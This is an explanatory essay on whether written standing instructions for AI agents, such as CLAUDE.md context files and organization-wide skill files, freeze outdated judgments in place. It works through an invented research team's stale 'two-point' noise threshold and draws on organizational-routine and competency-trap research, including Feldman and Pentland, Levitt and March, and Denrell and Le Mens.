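# Do written instructions for AI lock organizations into outdated judgments?

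## What are standing instructions for AI, and why might they fix a judgment in place?

Standing instructions are texts that an organization writes once and an AI system receives with every task they apply to. Companies use them to pass on working methods, such as how to lay out a report, which tests to run before changing a program, and when to believe an experimental result. They matter most for AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and work through many steps without a person directing each one. Zarzycki found in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) that by October 2026 roughly a quarter of the popular, active software projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code, kept such instructions.

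Methods rest on judgments that go out of date. When people carry a method in their heads, they have some chance of seeing it fail, because they each apply it a little differently and do the work themselves. Standing instructions may remove both the variation and the firsthand experience. An organization could then end up in lock-in, where it keeps applying a judgment it would reject if it reconsidered. An opposing view is that nobody can examine a method properly until somebody has written it down.

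### How the text reaches the model

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Whatever a company wants the agent to know about local practice therefore has to go in again. The agent can keep some notes of its own between sessions, as Anthropic explains, but people write the standing instructions.

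A company that offers an AI product usually writes a system prompt, which is text placed before anything the user types. Much of this text is routine. For example, Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from Claude Opus 4.5's system prompt saying that Claude should avoid bullet points and bold type if the user asks for minimal formatting. A company can rewrite its system prompt quickly, and outsiders often never see it. Anthropic publishes its own, but other labs keep theirs private. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wants its models to follow a chain of command that includes its published Model Spec and instructions from the company, developers and users.

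Software teams add a context file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, to the project's folder. The AGENTS.md website describes the format as a README for agents, after the file that introduces a project to human readers. The website's sample file includes steps for installing the project's components, a preference for single quotation marks, and an instruction to run the tests before committing a change to the project's history. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent finds the file when a session starts, adds its text to the prompt, and keeps it there throughout the session.

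Where the agent software places a text in the model's input affects how much weight the model gives it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) traced this placement for Claude Code. The software puts the context file in a message directly after the system prompt, under a preamble telling the model to follow these instructions exactly. The project's code reaches the model only when the agent opens a file, and then as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that hostile text in a web page can't redirect the agent. As a side effect, a sentence about the code in the context file ranks above the code itself. Even so, Anthropic calls the file "context, not enforced configuration". The model may fail to follow it, so a company that needs to block an action for certain has to use a different mechanism.

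Context files also differ in reach. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists four scopes, from one developer's private notes on one project to a file that the IT department places on every machine in the organization. Developers can use a setting to skip context files that don't concern them, but it doesn't work on the organization-wide file. A developer can still avoid that file by turning off all context files for a session.

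Longer procedures go into skill files (their makers call them "skills"), which an agent loads only when a task calls for them. A skill file is a small folder containing a main document and, optionally, scripts and reference material. According to Anthropic, the agent loads only the name and description of each skill at startup, and the model uses these to decide whether to read the main document. *Building agents with Skills* (2026) gives approximate lengths of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the name and description, 500 for the main document, and 2,000 or more for reference files. An agent can therefore have hundreds of procedures available, ranging from a status-report writer of about 100 lines to an RNA sequencing pipeline of more than 2,500.

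Organizations can give employees AI instructions that apply without the employees doing anything. According to Anthropic's *Provision and manage skills for your organization*, an owner of the company's account can upload a skill file that appears at once in everyone's list, already switched on. Users can switch it off for themselves but can't delete it. Employees can also publish their own skill files to a company library, where an owner may mark them "Required" and where they stay if their author leaves. An owner can stop employees from making their own. Anthropic's *What are skills?* gives the purpose as consistency, with every employee using the same approved workflows. OpenAI's *Skills in ChatGPT* describes a similar permission, which lets chosen members install skill files for colleagues so that ChatGPT uses them automatically. In April 2026, GitHub's *Copilot organization custom instructions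 are generally available* (2026) announced the full release of a feature that lets administrators set default instructions for GitHub's AI assistant across all of an organization's projects.

### Facts, rules and judgments

Codification means turning what people know how to do into explicit written rules or steps. The resulting instructions can look alike but differ a good deal in how someone could find out that they are wrong.

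"The dashboard uses React 18" is a factual claim that can become outdated. Xu and Wu document this happening at Supabase, a database company. Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a toolkit for building web pages, but a skill file in its project still gave the version as 18 for 13 days afterwards. Anyone who opened the code could have seen the mistake. A program can do some of this checking too. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) compares what context files claim about a project's architecture with the code itself.

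"Run the tests before committing" is a rule, not a factual claim, so you can't check it against the code. But you can tell from a log whether the agent obeyed it, and most people on the team could explain what it is for.

"Treat a gain under two points as noise" is a judgment worded as a rule. A log can show whether an agent followed it, as with any other rule, but it also assumes that measured differences of this size mostly come from chance. Whether that is true depends on the test, how many times the team ran it, and how big the real improvements were when somebody picked the number. The instruction includes none of this information, so to check it, a person has to think of repeating the measurements and know which ones to repeat. Worse, following the instruction removes the evidence against it. If the agent throws away every gain of one and a half points, nobody learns how those changes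 would have done.

These categories overlap in practice. Xu and Wu point out that "Use print() for progress messages" is worded as a command but records how the code looked when someone wrote the instruction. A command can also contain a judgment, which is harder to detect because there is no file to check it against. Zarzycki had language models sort the statements in a large sample of context files. In the average project, 52.6% were rules, 29.8% were descriptions, and 17.6% were references such as commands and pointers. Judgments were not a separate category, so these figures don't show how many of the rules are really judgments.

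Some organizations do mean to write judgments down. In *The data trap*, the consulting firm EY, which has an interest in selling the service, urges companies to do so. It gives the example of a senior compliance analyst who recognizes that a certain pattern of dealings, though within policy, has preceded three enforcement actions in the past 18 months. An agent without that knowledge would follow the policy and miss the pattern. But such knowledge reflects a particular period, and the date is easy to leave out when writing it down. Anthropic's skill files for scientists include one for choosing research problems, which depends much more on judgment than on checkable facts.

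*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants its models to have, weighs rules against judgment in general. Rules are transparent and predictable, and they make violations easy to spot, but following them rigidly leads to poor results in situations the rule-writers didn't anticipate. Good judgment adapts to new situations but is less predictable and harder for others to evaluate. The document is describing judgment that a person or model exercises case by case. A judgment in a standing instruction also began as someone's sense of a situation, but the agent now applies it as a rule. Others can easily check whether the agent obeyed the instruction, but it is still hard for them to evaluate whether the original judgment was good.

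### An invented example: the two-point line

Suppose six researchers are trying to improve a small language model, and AI agents run the experiments. An agent changes something in the training recipe, trains the model, scores it out of 100 on a test and compares the score with the previous best.

Before starting, the team trains the unchanged recipe several times and finds that its score varies with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.7, or about one point. A change with no effect would therefore gain two points, or two standard deviations, by luck about once in 44 tries. So the team adds a line to its context file saying to treat a gain under two points as noise and revert the change. This rule is sound because good ideas at this stage tend to be worth four points, and a change that good will show a gain of at least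 two points about 98 times in 100.

A year later, the team uses a much larger test and averages each score over several training runs, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points for a score and 0.28 for a difference between two scores. The team has also already made the easy improvements, so a good idea is now typically worth about one point. By the team's original reasoning, the bar should now be just under 0.6 points, and a one-point improvement would clear it more than nine times in ten. But nobody has changed the instruction, so the bar is still two points, and a one-point improvement clears it only about once in 5,000 tries.

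The agents keep reverting nearly every useful change, and the log fills up with failed ideas. The log would look the same if the project had run out of improvements. Meanwhile, an administrator impressed by the first year's results has turned the team's method into a skill file and made it available to the company's other research groups, even though their tests never had a standard deviation of 0.7.

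This set-up is realistic. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on the training of a small language model for two days. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. Under the project's instruction file, as summarized in the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, the agent gives each run five minutes, keeps a change if the result improves, and otherwise goes back to the previous state. This rule is also a judgment about evidence, and it is more permissive than the two-point line. Karpathy later applied the 20 improvements to a larger model, which sped up its training by 11%. That tested the changes the agent had kept, but not the ones it had discarded.

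### The case that standing instructions cause lock-in

The argument has five links.

1. The instruction stays in force after the reasons for it have gone.
2. Agents follow it even when the evidence in front of them points the other way.
3. Since all the agents work from the same text, differences in how the work is done shrink.
4. People who have stopped doing the work lose the practice they would need to notice the error.
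5. Correction slows, and the wrong judgment lasts longer than it would have among people working without the file.

An instruction is stale if it was right, or seemed right, when its author wrote it but no longer fits the facts. Staleness is hard to see because the reasons for an instruction are often missing. In the context files that Zarzycki studied, 74.0% of directives came with no reason, and only 10.8% of projects cited an incident or other evidence anywhere in their files. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in the invented team's file, so a new colleague who reads the instruction cannot tell which discovery should overturn it.

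The second link depends on how the text reaches the model. Suppose twenty changes in a row each show a gain of about one point. By chance alone, about half should have been losses, so the agent has good evidence in its context that the bar is wrong. But that evidence came from tool output, and an agent that follows its training will rank it below the instruction that set the bar and revert all twenty changes.

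Variation, in the third link, means differences in how the same work is done, which can show an organization what works better. Six people judging results by eye would probably disagree about a one-point gain, and one of them might stubbornly keep it and turn out to be right. Organizational researchers distinguish exploration, which is trying unfamiliar methods, from exploitation, which is refining and reusing known ones. The agents in the example explore a lot, trying hundreds of training recipes. But their way of *judging* a recipe is pure exploitation, and a manager who counts experiments would miss this.

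Deskilling is the loss of a person's ability to do a task unaided after a machine has taken it over. A researcher who has watched several hundred training runs gets a feel for how much a score varies. After a year of reading the agents' summaries instead, the researcher may lose that feel, and people who joined during the year may never have had it. The fourth link requires deskilling in the particular ability that would have let people catch the mistake, which is a narrower claim than saying their skills decline in general.

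The last link concerns error correction, the sequence by which an organization notices a wrong judgment, finds its cause, decides to change it and makes the change take effect. The earlier links mostly interfere with the first step, noticing. Some links could hold while others fail. If agents reliably reported the run of one-point gains, for example, it would matter much less that the researchers had lost their feel for the scores. The argument also requires that errors last longer in instruction files than they would have lasted in people's heads. Finding old errors in the files isn't enough, because habits go stale too, and organizations held on to bad ones long before AI.

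### The case that writing a judgment down makes it easier to correct

Without the file, the same team's two-point bar would be a habit that nobody could look up. Some of the researchers might use two points and others three, and perhaps none of them would ever have said it aloud. Changing it would mean persuading six people one at a time, and persuading them again when they slipped back.

The file puts the judgment in one line that anyone on the team can read and dispute. Project context files are normally under version control, so the team can find out who added the line and when. Anthropic's audit command for Claude Code looks for instructions written for older models, references to commands that don't exist, and files that contradict each other. It would be more useful for catching a stale fact than for catching the two-point line, but no comparable tool exists for habits. For ChatGPT,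 OpenAI gives administrators a page showing who owns each skill file and how often people used it in the past 30 days.

A written judgment also allows a test that is nearly impossible with people. The team can run the same agents over fifty old changes, once with the bar at two points and once at 0.6, and see which set of kept changes does better on new questions. Human judges would remember the first round. If the lower bar does better, the team can change the instruction in a minute, and the change can reach everyone. When an owner approves a new version of a published skill file, Anthropic's system automatically updates it for all its users, and the reviewer sees beforehand what has changed. Supabase's maintainers had to correct one file rather than retrain programmers.

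Someone who holds this view could add that the problem in the example was poorly written instructions, not the practice of writing them down. If the team had recorded that it set the bar by measuring how much the score varies and taking twice the standard deviation of a difference, the agents could have worked out the new bar themselves.

The two arguments mostly address different steps in correcting an error. The case for writing instructions down is strongest on the later steps, once somebody suspects an instruction is wrong, while the case for lock-in is mainly about whether anybody will suspect it. Provisioning favours neither side, since it spreads a bad judgment to the other research groups as fast as it spreads the fix. The two sides disagree largely about facts: how often people reopen these files, whether agents speak up when the evidence goes against an instruction, and whether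 the people reading the log still know enough to find a year of failed ideas suspicious.

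## How do organizations learn by carrying out routines, and what changes when AI carries them out?

A routine is a recognizable, repeated pattern of interdependent actions by which an organization gets work done. Examples include hiring and the way the invented research team decides whether to keep a change to its training recipe. Organizational researchers have argued for decades, mostly without AI in mind, about whether routines are mostly rigid or whether the people who carry them out tend to notice and repair their faults along the way. If people do tend to make these repairs, an organization that hands a routine to agents working from a file could lose more than it expects. It has less to lose if routines are mostly rigid even when people carry them out.

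### Programs and memory

In 1958 James March and Herbert Simon described much of working life as "performance programs", in which a condition triggers a response that somebody has already learned. A clerk who recognizes a familiar kind of order doesn't have to work out what to do with it. In 1982 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter added that a company keeps much of its know-how in its routines. Perhaps no single employee could explain how to make the product, but the company retains the knowledge by continuing to make it. They also saw routines as truces that let people with different interests get their work done.

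Both ideas suggest stability. Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) point out that scholars in this tradition likened routines to computer programs, though some of the same scholars also noted that routines adapt or mutate. If the comparison is right, a context file is hardly new. It writes down a program the organization was already running, for an AI that interprets it more literally than people do.

### What changed in a university's housing department

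In *Organizational Routines as a Source of Continuous Change*, Feldman (2000) studied the student housing department of a large university. She followed how it budgeted, hired and trained staff, and moved students in and closed the halls each year. Even these highly routine tasks kept changing, because the staff saw how one round had turned out and did the next one differently. For instance, moving-in day caused traffic jams around the halls, so the staff reworked the arrangements.

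Some of the changes were repairs of this sort, made after a bad result. Sometimes a good result revealed a possibility the staff hadn't considered, and they expanded the routine to include it. They also changed routines that were working, because the results fell short of their ideals about what life in a residence hall should do for a student. An organization that changes routines only when errors appear in a log would miss this last kind of change, since nothing has gone wrong.

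### How one performance can change the pattern

*Reconceptualizing organizational routines as a source of flexibility and change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) set out the terms that most later work uses. The *ostensive* aspect of a routine is the pattern people have in mind, such as "how we judge a result here". The *performative* aspect is what particular people do at a particular time and place. People use the pattern to guide their actions and explain them afterwards, and those actions create, maintain and modify the pattern. New practices can therefore arise, compete and survive inside a routine without anyone redesigning it.

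Suppose the six researchers are still judging results themselves in the year when their two-point bar has gone out of date. A change to the recipe shows a gain of 1.1 points. The researcher running it would normally discard it, but it also shortens the code, which she likes, so she repeats the comparison three times and gets a gain of about a point each time. The average of four comparisons has a standard deviation of only 0.14 points, so luck is no longer a plausible explanation. She mentions it at lunch, and a colleague goes back to one of his own near misses. A couple of months later, the next recruit is taught to "repeat a small gain before you drop it" instead of that "small gains are noise".

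It doesn't take much disobedience to start this. Suppose 100 changes in a year each bring a real gain of about a point, and the researchers break their rule for one in fifty of them, for whatever reason. The chance that at least one gets a second look is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If they break the rule only once in a thousand times, the chance is under 10%.

The same process can make a routine worse. *Beyond Routines as Things* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2016) lists many reasons why people keep a variation. It may be more effective, but it may also be easier, more fun, more familiar, or better suited to the interests of whoever manages the work. People may not even realize that they have varied anything. The team's bar could just as well have crept up from two points to three because discarding things is less work. A change counts as a correction only if somebody sees how it turned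 out and cares about the result.

### Adding a written artifact

Most routines also involve artifacts, such as forms, manuals and software. In *Designing routines*, Pentland and Feldman (2008) use a failed software implementation to warn against what their subtitle calls the folly of designing artifacts "while hoping for patterns of action". Several people carry out a routine together, and their actions create the pattern. A designer who expects software to produce the intended behavior has mistaken the routine for a thing. Pentland and Feldman suggest that designers instead map the varied sequences of action that people and tools actually go through.

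This warning fits procedure manuals, such as those companies wrote for ISO 9000 quality certification, because a human reader could always depart from the text. It fits AI agents less well, because an agent receives the file at the start of every session and mostly acts on it. Whoever writes the file therefore gets fairly close to the action they intended, at least in the part of the routine the agent performs.

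But that closeness comes with a break in Feldman and Pentland's loop, in which people reshape the shared pattern as a by-product of doing the work. An agent's session changes the pattern that the next agent starts from only if the agent saves a note or a person edits the file. Somebody therefore has to think the pattern needs changing and then change it on purpose.

### How flexible were routines in the first place?

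Not everyone accepts that routines are so changeable. Geiger and Schröder (2014), in *Ever-Changing Routines*, reviewed the "routine as change" literature and found several important shortcomings. They prefer to analyze routines in terms of following and breaking rules. This suits the example, because the researcher who kept the 1.1-point gain was breaking a rule, and much depended on how her colleagues reacted. Kesting (2023), in *(Ex)Change of Routines*, argues that routines are flexible enough for small changes but too rigid for radical ones. *The Persistence of Flexible Organizational Routines* draws on participant observation at a high-tech manufacturer, where a routine persisted even though people performed it flexibly.

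Omidvar, Safavi and Glaser (2022), in *Algorithmic Routines and Dynamic Inertia*, traced how the credit-rating agency Moody's changed its algorithmic rating routine in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Moody's kept changing the routine but never adapted. Its staff rethought the model only within limits, and their assumptions about the input data became fixed over time. This looks a lot like the two-point line, in that people kept making changes while relying on an old assumption, and it happened without language-model agents. A fair test of whether instruction files cause lock-in would therefore compare them with organizations like Moody's, as well as with Feldman's attentive housing staff.

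Koumakhov and Daoud argue in *Routine and reflexivity* (2017) that Feldman and Pentland's school has misread Simon, whose programs were never mindless. March and Simon wrote that the term "program" "is not intended to connote complete rigidity". For Simon, a program is a rule in a person's mind that the person still has to apply with some thought. Koumakhov and Daoud also find a logical fault in Feldman and Pentland's theory. If a routine includes both the rule and its enactment, then to "enact a routine" is partly to enact an enactment. They see little difference between March and Simon's view and Feldman's own remark that "people who think and feel and care" perform routines.

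March and Simon listed the situations in which a program leaves its user some discretion. One is when the user learned the program through experience or outside training rather than formal instruction. By their account, moving a rule from experienced people's heads into a file removes a source of discretion.

Simon's decision-maker also works in two stages, first classifying the situation and then calling up the rule for that class. The two-point line covers only the second stage. The first stage includes judging whether today's test is still the sort that the line's author had in mind. A person who had watched the original repeated runs might well wonder about that, and an agent could too, but a one-line instruction gives it no reason to.

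The critics are probably right about large changes. But lowering a bar from 2 points to 0.6 is a small change of the kind even Kesting would expect a human team to manage.

### What machine learning may take away

Balasubramanian, Ye and Xu (2022), in *Substituting Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, made the best-developed argument that automation damages this kind of learning. Much like Feldman, they start from the premise that organizations learn richly because people engage with their surroundings and develop different patterns of action, whereas a machine-learning model works by formal statistical analysis of past cases. In a later summary, *AI and Machine Learning*, Balasubramanian (2024) reduces the model's task to answering "Given x, what is the most likely y?"

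His example is a company that has 100 applicants for a job and wants to pick the best five. A model can do this in seconds, while people might need days. But the model relies on patterns in the company's earlier decisions, so it may pass over an excellent candidate who doesn't fit them. One could add that because the company never employs this person, it never collects the evidence that would have shown the model was wrong.

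Balasubramanian and colleagues expect two losses from this. Routines inside the organization become less diverse, since one model now does what many people used to do in their own ways. People also have less background knowledge about each routine, which they divide into causal, contextual and general knowledge. For the two-point bar, causal knowledge would be knowing that the bar depends on how much scores vary between runs. Contextual knowledge would be knowing that it came from one small test, and general knowledge would be a sense of how far to trust any measured difference. Both losses aggravate what they call the myopia of learning, a tendency to focus too much on the here and now.

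They propose this as a theory and did not measure it in companies. They also expect the risk to be weaker under some conditions and stronger under others, so the theory doesn't imply that every automated decision makes an organization stupider. Balasubramanian advises companies to weigh efficiency against diversity case by case, and to protect human judgment where differences in thinking are likely to be useful. That quite possibly includes deciding what counts as a discovery, but it may not include sorting routine invoices.

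This research concerns predictive models, and Balasubramanian acknowledges that it did not consider generative AI. The point about diversity still applies almost unchanged. If agents that share one context file replace six researchers, six slightly different standards become one, and March's 1991 model of organizational learning gives a reason to worry about that. Balasubramanian also maintained in May 2024 that people are still better than machines, in many contexts, at recognizing and correcting mistakes. Models have improved enormously since then, so it would be unwise to rely much on this claim. The worry about diversity doesn't depend on it, because even a hundred copies of an excellent judge will all miss the same improvements if they apply the same standard.

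The point about knowledge applies less well to context files. A fitted model stores its criteria as numbers that nobody can read as reasons, but a context file can give the reasons in plain English. Organizations can therefore use text to keep causal and contextual knowledge in a way that predictive models never allowed. Most don't, judging by how few of the directives in Zarzycki's sample came with a reason.

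Agents can also take more into account. A hiring model scores the fields its designers chose, while an agent can read the cover letter that explains an unusual career. But a company that retrains its hiring model on recent cases gives it some chance of following changes in the world, whereas a written instruction stays the same however much new data comes in.

### Agents vary too, but what becomes of the variation?

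Two agents with the same file and the same task may act differently, because language models normally generate text with an element of chance, and sometimes an agent will misapply an instruction. If the invented team's agents wrongly keep a gain of under two points one time in fifty, as often as the human researchers broke their rule, the same arithmetic gives an 87% chance that they will keep at least one real improvement that small in a year.

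When that happens, the training recipe improves by about a point, but the way of judging recipes stays the same. The next agent starts from the file and has no memory of the exception. If a person finds the exception in the log, it will look like a failure to follow instructions, and the obvious remedy is to word the instruction more firmly. People may ask a respected colleague why she broke a rule, but they are less likely to ask an agent.

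Human variation is also more persistent. If one of the six researchers always repeats near misses and handles a sixth of the work, she will have followed up about 17 real improvements by the end of the year and can show her colleagues the pattern. Agents that deviated at random one time in six would follow up just as many, but in separate sessions, so no agent would see the pattern. The organization therefore has a better chance of learning from human deviation, even when agents deviate just as often.

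However, agents' runs leave logs, so a team could search for every time an agent broke the rule and check how the change did afterwards. Feldman had to spend a long time in a housing department to find out the same about people. A team can also create variation on purpose by giving some agents a lower bar.

How the shared text is written may also matter. *Improving Today, Narrowing Tomorrow* (2026) models firms that learn from a common source. It finds that diversity falls quickly when firms copy the leaders but is preserved when they use local judgment to choose from a shared set of options. By analogy, a file could list several ways to handle a small gain and the conditions under which each makes sense. The paper also warns that common practices can outlive their usefulness, so popularity is a poor test of a practice after conditions change. This is a particular hazard with agents, because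 a thousand runs that all apply the two-point bar can make it look like an established standard even though one person chose it once.

### An accounting firm automates its invoices

In *Transition to Human-AI Work* (2024), Ruissalo studied a large Finnish company that does other firms' accounts as it introduced a machine-learning system to enter the account and tax codes for purchase invoices. The study is based on 66 interviews conducted there between January 2020 and December 2021. Before the system was introduced, the company's accountants entered most of these codes by hand, glancing at the details of each invoice to make sure the codes were right.

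The developers wanted to imitate this as faithfully as they could. But they relied on spoken feedback and only briefly watched the work a couple of times, so they learned mainly the ostensive side of the routine, the work as people describe it. When the system went into limited use in September 2020, it often made mistakes and even marked some wrong entries as certain to be correct.

The accountants learned a good deal from these failures because they had to check every entry that might be wrong. This made them think about why particular invoices needed particular treatment, and they became better at explaining what they did. The data scientists used these explanations to repair the model. For about six months, the routine was probably as open to discussion as it had ever been.

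After the repairs worked, the system went into full use in March 2021. The developers moved on to maintenance, and their regular exchanges with the accountants ended. The accountants now concentrated on the entries the model flagged as uncertain. They saw the rest only in a final report, without the invoice details, and went back to the original if a figure didn't fit the usual pattern. Some wondered whether they had begun to take the system's suggestions for granted without noticing, and newer recruits didn't recognize it as a separate system.

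Under this arrangement, only some of the model's errors get back to it as corrections. When accountants correct an uncertain entry, they improve the data that the model learns from. But if the model confidently repeats an error from last year's entries, the new entry won't appear on the list of uncertain cases or stand out in a report that people compare with past entries. A judgment that was once right but is now outdated would escape notice in the same way. Ruissalo didn't count how many such errors got through, and the accountants could switch the system off for a client where it performed badly. The study also covers only one company with a predictive model, so it can't establish how teams behave around agents that follow written instructions. Still, the interviews show that people can stop discussing a routine because its automation has become good.

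*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) describes a better outcome for a pump-service team, whose members turned results from an AI system into new rules in conventional rule-based software. In the process, the service technicians learned how to approach data analysis, and the data analysts learned how the pumps worked. The team talked informally while it worked and passed its findings to other departments through a formal reporting system. Its members learned by writing the rules, presumably because technicians and analysts each needed something the other knew. The Finnish accountants and data scientists had been learning from each other in much the same way, until the system worked well enough that they no longer had to talk.

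## When does being good at a method keep an organization from finding a better one?

Ruissalo's accountants stopped discussing how they coded invoices because the new system had started to work well. Something similar can happen without any automation or any failure. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, called this a competency trap. An organization gets good results from an inferior method, so it uses that method more and becomes better at it. Meanwhile, it gets too little practice with a superior method to get good results from it.

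The trap arises because organizations learn which method to use while they are learning to use each method well. In Levitt and March's software example, people work out which program they prefer while getting faster at the one they already use, so their results reflect practice as well as the program's quality.

Practice can greatly reduce costs. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production from the 1930s and the Second World War that found that the direct labor cost of the nth airframe was roughly C₁ × n⁻ᵃ, where C₁ is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, the cost falls by a fifth each time the total number built doubles, and the first airframe takes about nine times as much labor as the thousandth. A factory that compared its thousandth airframe of one design with its first of another would learn very little about the designs.

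In a competency trap, the current method may work as well as it ever did, or better, unlike the invented team's two-point line, which stayed the same after the facts changed. The mistake is judging the method to be the best available, and a log of its errors won't reveal that mistake.

### A better method that fails its trial

Suppose a company's current method for some task succeeds 70% of the time. A new method succeeds 50% of the time on its first use, gains 1.75 percentage points with each further use and levels off at 85%. The company doesn't know this, so it tries the new method ten times.

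The new method's success rate averages about 58% over those ten uses. It would need at least eight successes to beat 70%, which would happen only about 13 times in 100. An organization that relies on the trial will therefore usually reject the better method. People are also unlikely to notice the method improving, since its average rises only from 2.7 successes in the first five uses to 3.1 in the next five.

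The new method first beats the old one on the thirteenth use, when its success rate reaches 71%. Its cumulative record doesn't catch up until the twenty-fifth use, because it includes the early failures.

Getting through this losing stretch would do the company little harm. Over the first twelve uses, it would have about 1.2 more failures than with the old method. Over a hundred uses, it would have about 81 successes instead of 70. If the company stops after ten uses, it has already had nearly all of the extra failures and misses the later gains.

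Levitt and March expect an organization to replace an old method if the alternative has much greater potential. That is reassuring only if the potential is visible early. A new method that eventually reached 95% would do no better in this trial, because its first ten uses would look the same.

### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Levinthal and March (1993), in *The Myopia of Learning*, placed the trap within a wider account of what learning from experience tends to overlook.

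An organization that is good at a method overlooks the long run, because refining a familiar method brings quicker and more certain returns than trying an unfamiliar one. Levinthal and March give the example of Ford, which became extremely good at making the Model T cheaply. When Ford finally moved to the Model A, it had to shut the factory for a long time.

Learning also leads firms to neglect what would benefit them as a group. A firm that tries something new takes the loss if it fails, while others can copy it if it works. Each firm may therefore do best by waiting, but if they all wait, there is nothing to copy. The same could happen between teams in one company. A library of shared skill files makes copying very easy, which helps a discovery spread but doesn't reward the team that worked through the first twenty-five uses.

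Finally, organizations give too little weight to failures when they learn from experience. As an organization gets better at what it does, it fails less often, and its people may become more confident than their record justifies. Organizations also promote people who have succeeded, some of whom were lucky. In the invented example, the administrator who spread the two-point line to other research groups had seen only its good first year.

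Levinthal and March say that learning usually improves an organization's average performance. They also say that an organization can explore too much, but they think exploitation drives out exploration more often, partly because feedback from exploitation is clearer and arrives sooner.

### Why more exploration doesn't remove the bias

In *Revisiting the competency trap*, Denrell and Le Mens (2020) showed mathematically that looking further ahead and exploring more isn't enough to avoid the trap. Their learner is rational, has foresight, and follows an optimal strategy for balancing exploration and exploitation. It chooses among alternatives with identical expected values, some with high initial payoffs that fall with practice and others with low initial payoffs that rise. The learner still comes to prefer the ones that start high.

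They attribute this to an asymmetry in error correction. If you overrate a method, you keep using it and disappointing results correct your estimate, but if you underrate it, you stop using it and get no more results that could correct you. People easily underrate a method that starts badly. Denrell has used the same idea to explain other mistaken beliefs, including some kinds of discrimination, since people who avoid whatever turned out badly collect a biased set of experiences.

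Even a rational learner may do this. Suppose one new method in ten improves as in the example, the other nine stay at 50%, and 25 uses are enough to tell which is which. Testing a method that never improves causes five extra failures. Testing one that improves causes almost none over the 25 uses, and afterwards it produces 0.15 more successes per use. On average, the test is worthwhile only if the company expects to do the task more than about 300 times afterwards. A company with 200 tasks ahead of it would be right to skip the test, even though it has a one-in-ten chance of missing a better method.

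So some methods that improve with practice aren't worth searching for. For those that are, the length of the trials can matter more than their number. With a hundred uses available, the company could run ten trials of ten uses each. These would include one improving method on average, but it would pass only 13% of the time. Or the company could run four trials of 25 uses each and judge each method only on its last ten uses. These would include only 0.4 improving methods on average, but such a method would get at least eight successes about 75% of the time. The longer trials would find the better method more than twice as often and would also pass fewer of the methods that never improve.

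The advice to "explore more" is therefore incomplete, because a company could follow it by running many short trials and reject late bloomers faster than before. Even the longer trials miss a quarter of the improving methods they include. Denrell and Le Mens conclude that a wide range of selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers.

Overconfident people can partly remedy this problem in human organizations. Levinthal and March point out that a mistaken belief in the value of exploration can break the trap, and that overconfidence often ends in disaster but sometimes benefits the organization. An enthusiast who insists that the new method just needs another month is usually wrong, but would be right in the example. An agent instructed to drop whatever fails its trial won't persist like this unless someone writes that persistence into its instructions.

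### Evidence from banks and aircraft makers

In 1996, William Barnett and Morten Hansen tested a related idea on retail banks in Illinois. They argued that competition makes an organization learn and become a stronger competitor, which forces its rivals to learn too. They expected recent experience of competition to help an organization and old experience to become a competency trap. When they estimated banks' failure rates, competition a bank had faced in the distant past went with a higher risk of failure, but recent competition did not. Banks that had faced many different cohorts of rivals also did worse, as Barnett and Hansen had predicted.

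These results are consistent with the trap, but they don't show that it caused them. Barnett and Hansen measured exposure to competition, not practice at a particular way of lending or taking deposits. A bank with a long history of competition might also have had other problems, such as branches in towns that people had since left.

In *Does experience imply learning?*, Anand, Mulotte and Ren (2016) studied 437 aircraft projects that manufacturers introduced by developing the aircraft alone, developing it with a partner or licensing someone else's design. Firms did better with a method they had used more, but they don't choose methods at random. Those that are good at working with partners, for example, will probably do it often. Once Anand and colleagues allowed for this, the positive effect of experience was no longer statistically significant.

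Ren, a senior fellow at the Wharton School's Mack Institute, sees this as further evidence of the competency trap. She explains in the institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know* that the projects date from 1944 to 2000. She says firms kept repeating what they had done well, which narrowed their choices to a few options, and she thinks they may have missed better ones.

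The evidence supports only the part of the theory in which firms return to what they are already good at. A competency trap also requires that practice improve the inferior method, and that effect faded when Anand and colleagues corrected for selection. The study also doesn't identify a better option that the firms passed up, so some of the repetition may have been sensible specialization.

Mulotte (2014) had earlier examined 278 aircraft introductions by 94 firms between 1948 and 2000. Firms had the most to gain from experience when they developed aircraft alone, less in joint projects, and rather little in licensing. If that is right, a firm new to in-house development might give it up too early, because persistence helps most there. The later finding about selection is a reason for caution here too.

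Ren argues that repetition lets firms draw valid conclusions about what makes them efficient in operational work such as manufacturing, but much less so in corporate development, such as acquisitions and new product launches. Much of what AI agents do under standing instructions is frequent, repeated work with fairly quick results, which makes it more like manufacturing. The part of the theory that looks weakest for aircraft launches is therefore more plausible for agents.

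### When the practice is in the file

Agents start each session without memory of earlier ones, so most of an organization's experience with a particular way of using them builds up in the context file or skill file, one correction at a time.

Each of these corrections improves the current method and so raises the success rate a rival must beat. If a year of added lines lifts the 70% method to 75%, the new method's cumulative record would catch up on the 37th use instead of the 25th. If the added lines lift the old method to 80%, it would catch up on the 74th. The new method is still better, at 85%, but its advantage has shrunk to five points, and the trial needed to reveal it is about three times as long.

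A trial of the new method can also be less fair than it looks. If an agent uses it ten times and nobody records in the file what went wrong, each use is in effect a first attempt. The success rate stays near 50% instead of averaging 58%, and a longer trial won't help.

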